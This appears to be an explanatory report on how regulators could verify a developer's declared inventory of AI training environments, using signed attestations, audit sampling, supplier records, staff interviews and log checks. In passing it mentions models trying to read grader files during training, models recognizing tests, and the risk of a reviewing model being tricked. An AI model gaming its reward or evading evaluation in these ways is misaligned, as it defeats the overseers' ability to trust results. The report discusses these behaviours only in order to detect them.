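A bill of materials lists items, and an *attestation* is a signed statement about how someone made or used one of them. In-toto, an open framework for attestations, records each step of a process in a *link file*, which contains hashes of the step's inputs (materials) and outputs (products). The person or machine that carried out the step signs this file. The project's owner signs a separate file, the *layout*, which lists the expected steps, who must sign each one, and which products must reappear as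 materials in later steps.

The invented example below follows the date library from its image to a trained model. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| Step | Materials | Products | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the sandbox image | Build file `3a1…`, library `77c…` | Image `51f…` | Build platform |
| Run the rollouts | Image `51f…`, grader `d2c…`, weights `08e…` | Transcripts and scores `b60…` | Sandbox service |
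| Update the weights | Weights `08e…`, transcripts `b60…` | New weights `f94…` | Training cluster |

If someone replaced the image after the first step, the second step would record a different hash and the chain would break. The last step is harder to protect. If the training cluster also used transcripts from an undeclared environment and left them out of its link file, the new weights would be different, but nobody would notice, because nobody knows in advance what their hash should be. The inspector therefore has to trust whatever wrote that link file.

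Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) deals with this problem for ordinary software. It grades the evidence of how a program was built, which is usually in in-toto's format. Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign that record. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the code it is building, so a programmer can't easily forge the record. The equivalent for environments would be a training platform whose signing key the developer's engineers couldn't use.

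### AIBoMGen and its fixed workflows

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small platform of this kind, built by researchers at Ghent University and the Belgian research center imec. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform trains the model in a container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto link file. It then writes and signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. The engineer never handles the signing key, and anyone with the platform's public key can check the result.

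Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were tiny jobs on one computer, so the figure doesn't apply to a large language model, but it suggests that keeping such a record need not slow training much.

The main drawback of AIBoMGen is that engineers can't run their own code on it and can only choose from approved workflows. These currently use Google's TensorFlow software to train models that classify things or predict numbers from images and tables. Vandendriessche and colleagues explain that an engineer who could run any code during training might bypass the recording, falsify the bill of materials or alter the files.

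This restriction would rule out almost all the training an environment inspector cares about. Developers write their own harnesses and graders, and in a software-repair task the model also writes commands. The model's commands are easier to handle because they run in a sandbox and the signer can be on another machine. Graders needn't be a serious obstacle either, since a platform can hash a grader without trusting it. The developer's training program is the hardest to accommodate. It has to read transcripts and change weights, so a dishonest developer could have it read transcripts without reporting them.

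A regulator could approve a few standard training programs, but developers constantly modify theirs, and waiting for approval would slow research. Vandendriessche and colleagues hope that *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor, will eventually let a platform run a wider range of code safely, but they note that researchers have repeatedly extracted information from such hardware.

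It also matters who runs the platform. AIBoMGen is meant to be a neutral observer, and its creators suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back a larger version. A developer that ran the platform on its own cluster would be vouching for itself. AIBoMGen records every job it runs, but it can't record jobs run elsewhere.

### A sample record

The developer, environment, numbers and hashes in the record below are invented for illustration. No regulator or standards body has adopted these fields. The third column shows where each entry could go in CycloneDX.

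| Field | Entry | Place in CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `example-labs/repo-repair` | Component |
| Version | 2.3.0, with version 0.4.1 of the environment library | Component |
| Taskset | 1,200 repair tasks, `4e1…`; 900 copied from a public taskset, with a link to it | Data component |
| Image hash | 310 images, with a hash for each; the date library uses `51f…` | Container components |
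| Harness | `patch-loop` 0.8.1, `a90…`; up to 60 turns; one container for the whole rollout | Component and added properties |
| Tools | Run a command, edit a file, submit | Added property |
| Network rule | No outside connections; firewall settings `6bd…` | Added property |
| Grader hash | `d2c…`, covering the code, the tests and the run's scoring settings | Component |
| Generator | A language model rewrote 300 prompts; its exact version and instructions, `c35…` | Workflow |
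| Declared use | Training, in run 417, from 12 to 16 October 2026 | Workflow |
| Rollouts | 96,000 started; 94,500 used to update weights; 1,500 discarded | Added property |
| Models trained | `example-coder` 3, from weights `08e…` to weights `f94…` | Workflow input and output |
| Transcripts | All kept; 6,000 also used to train `example-mini` by imitation | Workflow |
| Unknown | Original authors of 14 tasks | Added property |
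| Withheld | Text of 200 customers' prompts; hashes supplied | Added property |
| Record made | By the training program, during the run | Metadata |
| Signature | Example Labs, 16 October 2026 | Signature |

An inspector could tell from the harness entry alone that the environment is agentic, because it allows many turns in one container.

The grader entry covers more than one file because the tests and the run's settings also affect the reward. The inventory includes transcripts because the smaller model, `example-mini`, never acted in this environment but learned from models that did. Without the transcripts entry, a developer could truthfully leave `example-mini` out of its declaration.

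The inventory needs separate lines for *unknown* and *withheld* items. Example Labs may have a good reason to protect its customers' text, and the inspector can ask to read a few prompts on the company's premises and compare their hashes with those in the list. But if the company had marked the grader as withheld, the record would be nearly useless. CISA similarly lets recipients treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

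A real inventory would contain one such record for each environment and run, so a large developer might file thousands. The training software could supply most entries, but a person would need to write the declared use and the lines stating what is unknown or withheld.

### What the signature would prove

The signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since. The next table applies this to the sample record.

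| What happens | Would checking the signature and hashes reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the record after signing | Yes |
| The developer gives the inspector a different grader | Yes, because the hash doesn't match |
| The number of rollouts is wrong | No |
| The sandboxes could reach the internet after all | No |
| The developer wrote the record only after the inspector asked for it | No, unless a third party dated it |
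| The run also used a second environment | No |

The signature shows who made the statement and exactly which files it describes, assuming that nobody has stolen the private key. It doesn't establish what nuclear inspectors call correctness or completeness. For ordinary software, CISA likewise treats accuracy, coverage and completeness as separate from the signature, and its minimum elements don't include methods for checking them.

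Signatures are still worth requiring, because they make it hard for a developer to change its account later. An author can also mark a list in CycloneDX as "complete". The mark doesn't prove that the list is complete, but if a regulator required it, a developer that left out an environment would have signed a false statement and could not defend itself by claiming that nobody had asked about that environment.

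### Mistakes in real bills of materials

These lists also contain honest mistakes. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the programs that generate software lists often give different results for the same software, because they read files and trace dependencies differently. CISA writes that the tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but it gives no error rate. Until someone publishes one, an inspector would be wise to generate the list with two programs and look into any differences.

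Documentation for AI is often incomplete. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite studies finding that more than 60 percent of models and 70 percent of datasets on Hugging Face lack a complete model card, the standard description of what a model or dataset is for and how it was made. An engineer at a startup told them that documentation is usually a low priority there. When a large software company tried the SPDX fields, automatic tools could fill in only 40 percent of them for other companies' models. A developer should do better with its own environments because it has the original files and logs, but it might have the same trouble with environments it bought.

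A record can also be complete and properly formatted but wrong. The CycloneDX guide's example gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a general-knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which should contain the score but doesn't. Software that checks only whether the right fields contain numbers would accept this record.

All of this favors a short form that software fills in during training. The SPDX group made only 11 of its AI and dataset fields compulsory because it expected a longer list to put people off. A regulator could require somewhat more, since developers would have to comply, but every field that someone fills in from memory would add errors. Those errors would make it harder to tell a careless developer from a dishonest one.

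None of these figures measures deliberate omission, which is harder to detect in an environment inventory than in a software bill of materials. CISA expects customers to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect a program if the faulty component isn't on the program's list. They can test that conclusion because the components are inside the program, where analysis tools can search for unlisted ones. A trained model doesn't contain its environments, and existing tests of its weights or answers can't reliably reveal which ones the developer used.

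## Checking a declared inventory

An inspector can't recover a model's environments from its weights, so checking an inventory means comparing it with files, bills and what people say. No regulator has carried out such an inspection. The eight steps below are suggestions based on financial auditing, checks that environment builders already run, and proposals for AI treaties.

Suppose Example Labs, the invented developer from the sample record, declares that it trained a model on all 23 tasksets in Prime Intellect's July release, which contain about 365,000 tasks in total.

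### 1. Fix the scope and unit

The regulator first has to decide which models, dates and computers the inventory covers, and what counts as one entry. Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* treats the code for a task's tools and rewards as part of the task. Defining an entry this way would be sensible, because the same question with a different grader would need its own entry.

If the scope of a declaration rule is poorly defined, a developer can submit an incomplete list that nobody can prove wrong. For example, if the rule covers only "environments used to train this model", Example Labs could truthfully omit the environments it used to train an earlier model, even if the new model started from that model's weights.

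### 2. Receive the inventory

The developer should sign and file the inventory before it learns which entries the inspector will check. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every important record in an AI audit should also state whether the recording finished, what population it came from, and what its maker left out and why.

In one cited case, a company stored hashes for 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those 82 cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the same size limit. The hashes were correct for the text the company had read, but that text was incomplete. An export of training logs could stop early in the same way, so the inspector should ask how many runs took place as well as how many the file contains. The inspector should also ask for an explanation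 of any gap in the run numbers, such as an inventory that lists runs 417 and 419 but not 418.

### 3. Match hashes to stored files

The inspector copies the declared files to a computer that the developer doesn't control and recomputes the hashes. A program can do this for every task, though large container images will take longer. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a rebuilt image or a corrected grader.

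*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, tells auditors to consider whether counting a missing document as an error would change their conclusion, and whether the reason it is missing casts doubt on the managers' integrity. An inspector could treat missing graders the same way. Files on the disk that match no inventory entry are also worth checking, since they may belong to an environment the developer left out.

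### 4. Classify a sample

A matching hash shows that the inspector has the right file, but not that the developer described it correctly. Somebody has to read the code and decide whether the environment is agentic, which tools it offers and what it rewards.

*POSEIDON* (2026), which turns scientific code into training environments, uses a review process that is a good model for checking a declared inventory. Three auditors with research experience review each environment, and at least one knows the environment's scientific field. They follow a written rubric without seeing the automatic checker's verdict, and discuss disagreements only after all three have recorded their decisions. A senior auditor settles any disagreements that remain. An inspectorate should also hide the developer's own label from its reviewers.

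If reviewers often disagreed, that would suggest a vague rule more than a dishonest developer. Even the researchers in Cihon and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about which actions agents could take.

AI could do much of the reading. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses an AI auditor to examine a task's prompt, environment and tests, with or without the record of an agent's attempt. The auditor looks for unfair tasks, but an inspector could have it look for several turns and lasting state instead. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one AI agent builds environments and another audits them, with instructions to treat the builder as an adversary and distrust its comments and claims. An inspector's AI would need similar instructions, because a developer can easily add a "single-turn only" comment to code that allows many turns.

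Several AI reviewers may add less than they seem to. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that models from the same family tend to miss the same things. If two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 20 percent of the errors (m = 0.2), two independent reviewers would both miss 4 percent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 12 percent, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer would catch nothing that the first had missed. The inspector should therefore use models from different families, preferably not the developer's, and have people recheck some of the results.

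### How many entries to check

Suppose a share p of the entries is misdescribed and the inspector checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a correct entry, so

chance of finding at least one misdescribed entry = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to Example Labs' list.

| Misdescribed tasks out of 365,000 | Share | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
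|---|---|---|
| 18,250 | 5% | 59 |
| 3,650 | 1% | 299 |
| 365 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 89 | 0.024% | About 12,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. If 1 percent of the entries are misdescribed, about 299 random checks will probably find at least one of them, whether the list has 365,000 entries or ten million. If all 299 turn out to be correct, the inspector can say only that the misdescribed share is probably below 1 percent. In a list of 365,000, that could still be more than 3,000 tasks.

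The last row uses the size of Terminal-Bench 2, and a developer can train an agent on those 89 tasks alone. If Example Labs had described that taskset as a quiz, 299 random checks would have only a 7 percent chance of including any of its tasks. An inspector who looked at all 23 tasksets would be sure to see it.

The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to examine the most important items in full, and suggests sorting the rest into groups of similar items and sampling each group. An inspector could check 100 tasks from each taskset, or every task in the two tasksets that have fewer than 100. This would take 2,239 checks and give a 95 percent chance of detecting an error that affected 3 percent of any one large taskset.

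Sampling rollouts from the training logs may be even better, because a few tasks can account for much of the training. If the 89 tasks had supplied 5 percent of the rollouts, a random sample of 59 rollouts would probably include at least one from those tasks.

These figures assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they recognize only half, they need 598 checks instead of 299 to detect an error rate of 1 percent.

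Sampling the inventory can reveal errors in its entries but not omissions. If Example Labs left out a twenty-fourth taskset, the inspector could read all 365,000 declared tasks without finding it. Financial auditors have the same problem when a company leaves purchases off its books. The PCAOB's answer is to sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as the company's later payments.

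### 5. Run sampled environments

Running an environment can expose errors that reviewers missed in the code. Prime Intellect's software has a `validate` command that tests each task with its reference fix and again with no fix, and a `debug` command that runs any chosen command inside a task's sandbox. Neither command needs a model. The inspector should then run a model through a few rollouts with the declared harness, and use the declared grader to score some saved attempts from training.

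If an environment is declared single-turn but responds to an action and waits for another, its inventory entry is wrong. If the declared grader gives saved attempts different scores from those in the logs, training may have used another grader. Unreliable tests can also change scores, so the inspector should repeat the grading before drawing a conclusion.

The logs can support a much broader check. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how a model's developers audited their own training across 147 environments. Every one to three days, they extracted records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, including all tool results, rewards and errors. They used programs to search these records for signs of trouble, such as attempts to read the grader's files or many sessions with identical scores. They also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment and confirmed every finding in the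 raw logs.

An inspector could use session records collected to find faults and cheating to compare the tools a model called with those in the declared inventory. This check needs no sampling because a program reads every session.

### 6. Compare with purchases and suppliers' records

The inspector then starts from outside records and looks for matching entries in the inventory. Useful records include suppliers' invoices, bills for rented sandboxes and paid searches, and download records from image registries. Only a few dozen startups specialize in environments, so an inspector with the legal power could ask all of them what they had sold to Example Labs.

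Suppose a supplier reports selling Example Labs 200 tasks about updating customer records, but the declared inventory has no such tasks. Example Labs might have used them only for evaluation, or never used them. The inspector should get the supplier's copy, compute the tasks' hashes and search the training logs for those hashes.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat financial audits and information from suppliers as supplements to stronger methods, partly because companies can forge documents. Forgery becomes riskier when an employee might report it. They also suggest asking whether a company's spending makes sense, such as when an AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A developer of spreadsheet tools that rents thousands of sandboxes with web browsers would deserve similar questions. But environments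 that are free or built in-house leave no invoice, so an inventory can match the bills perfectly and still be incomplete.

### 7. Interview staff

Employees may know about environments that don't appear in any outside record. The inspector should talk to the engineers who write graders and run the training, but also to people in purchasing, finance and data-centre operations.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of the developer and the inspectorate would be in the room but unable to see the screen. An inspector could use this arrangement to show engineers their team's entries and ask what is missing. This may be the most direct test of completeness.

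If two engineers describe a project that isn't in the inventory, the inspector should first check whether it is listed under another name. It is also a warning sign if engineers give word-for-word identical answers, because managers may have coached them.

Rewards could encourage people to come forward. Scher points to the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirms the claim.

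Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. But far fewer people would know about any particular environment, and automated task writers like General Agent will reduce that number further.

### 8. Escalate discrepancies

Every real inventory will contain errors, so the regulator needs a graded response. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then investigating the suspicious area more closely, and then using more intrusive methods than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the developer switch off some of its computers during the investigation. Partial penalties could deter a developer from committing many small, ambiguous violations.

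The inspector would first ask Example Labs what it did with the 200 customer-record tasks. If the answer conflicted with the training logs, the inspector could check all of that supplier's deliveries and interview the people who ordered them.

The cause of an error matters more than the number of errors. The PCAOB notes that fraud ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry than a mistake does. A faulty script that put the wrong turn limit in a thousand entries needs a correction, while one forged log is a reason to doubt the rest. Escalation can be too slow, leaving questions open for years, or too hasty, as when an inspector halts a company's work over a clerical mistake. Deadlines agreed in advance would help with both problems.

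### Which methods are ready

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many measures appear in more than one. Three closely related reports are the most directly relevant to inventories, although none was written for reinforcement-learning environments.

Scher asks how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research, and lists 28 mechanisms. Eight aim to uncover or prevent secret projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves, five check how known AI chips are used, and three try to stop dangerous knowledge or systems from spreading. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long various methods would take to develop. They conclude that most need years of research,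 but physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each, in principle, detect violations by itself: security features inside AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. They consider the layers that rely on people to be the most readily available. The table covers the methods most relevant to an inventory.

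| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Signed statements from several employees | Easy to introduce, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent violator |
| Keeping records and disclosing them on request | Scher considers this easier than resident auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Resident auditors | Not used for AI in this way; US nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
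| AI review of code and data | One to four years, by Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate for reviews that keep the material secret |
| Re-running parts of the training | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Proving which data trained a model | Needs research, especially for reinforcement learning |

Similar AI tools already look for bugs in ordinary code. Scher sees two remaining difficulties in using them for compliance. Inspectors would have to make sure that the right review happens every time and that the developer can't trick the reviewing model.

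Reinforcement learning makes the last method in the table harder to use. Existing techniques for proving which data trained a model work best when the data's order is random and fixed in a way that others can verify. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new rollouts as it trains, so nobody can shuffle them beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest instead checking how the data was generated, which would mean examining the environments and the training program.

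*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level adds short-notice visits, hardware checks and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The scale's creators consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A regulator could therefore begin most of the eight steps now, but shouldn't expect them to catch a government determined to deceive inspectors.

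### When an environment is missing from the list

If a developer keeps an environment off its inventory, the inspector has to rely on bills, people, unexplained rollouts and the finished model. Scher proposes that outsiders test models for unexplained gains in ability. An unexpectedly capable agent would be a good reason to investigate, but not proof of an undeclared environment, because researchers can't yet accurately predict what abilities a given kind of training will produce. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests.

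Baker and colleagues' verification layers would not cover all agent training because they target projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They are meant to verify a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the second rule with very little computing. Agent training can use that little computing. Prime Intellect reports training the model GLM-4.5-Air on Scale-SWE's software tasks in two days with six servers, which would normally hold about 48 chips in total.

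*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the problem by monitoring the connection between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world. This could help account for rollouts in sandboxes that a developer rents elsewhere, but not for those in the same data centre. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and the eight steps would not find one unless the inspector learned of it from a person or a bill.

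A large omission by an ordinary company would still be risky, since it would probably require false records and the silence of many employees. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report notes that companies tend to be less willing than governments to break the rules, so a domestic regulator may not need every method that a treaty would. A small team that owns its computers and builds its own environments would be much harder to catch.

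Governments could also try to keep environments from reaching such a team. Scher lists high-quality reinforcement-learning environments among the data whose spread they might limit. Limits would delay a secret project at first, but they wouldn't show whether one existed, and many environments are already public.

### Trade secrets, cost and abuse

Developers have good reason to worry about their trade secrets. A collection of environments reveals what a company plans to sell next, and a central store of every developer's graders would attract spies. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only their findings.

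Baker and colleagues also describe secured computers that would run agreed tests on a developer's data and release little more than a yes or no. The UK AI Security Institute has tried an early version for safety tests of models, with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But the hardware may not be secure enough, and a yes-or-no answer is of limited use to an inspector who has to judge whether a description is fair. If people read the code instead, some leakage is probably unavoidable. An AI reviewer is a possible compromise, because the inspectorate could erase its memory afterwards.

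The cost of inspection would be modest for a large developer. Three people spending half an hour each on every one of the 2,239 sampled tasks would take about 3,400 hours, or two years of one person's time. The same inspection could overwhelm a university group, which is a reason to exempt small projects or have AI do most of the reading. Keeping records should add little to the cost, at least for text. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a large model's inputs and outputs costs about 0.01 percent as much as running the model.

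Abuse is the most serious objection, because better technology won't remove it. Scher warns that governments could use verification powers for political repression, for suppressing legitimate research or for extending surveillance. An official could also pass a company's plans to a favoured rival. Baker and colleagues would confine interviews to agreed subjects and require several parties to approve any penalty. Scher suggests that an international judge could authorize searches.

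The two reports disagree about lie detectors. Scher includes research on them among the 28 mechanisms but acknowledges that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Because lie detectors could be abused, Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better ones. Their caution seems right for environment inventories, since an inspector can check what an engineer says against logs and invoices.

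Safeguards also depend on who employs the inspector. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0, for a developer that reviews itself, to 3, for an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the developer and has an enforceable right of access. Most outside audits of algorithms score below 3 because the audited company pays for them. A government inspectorate could score 3, but it would need courts or another independent body to hear developers' complaints.
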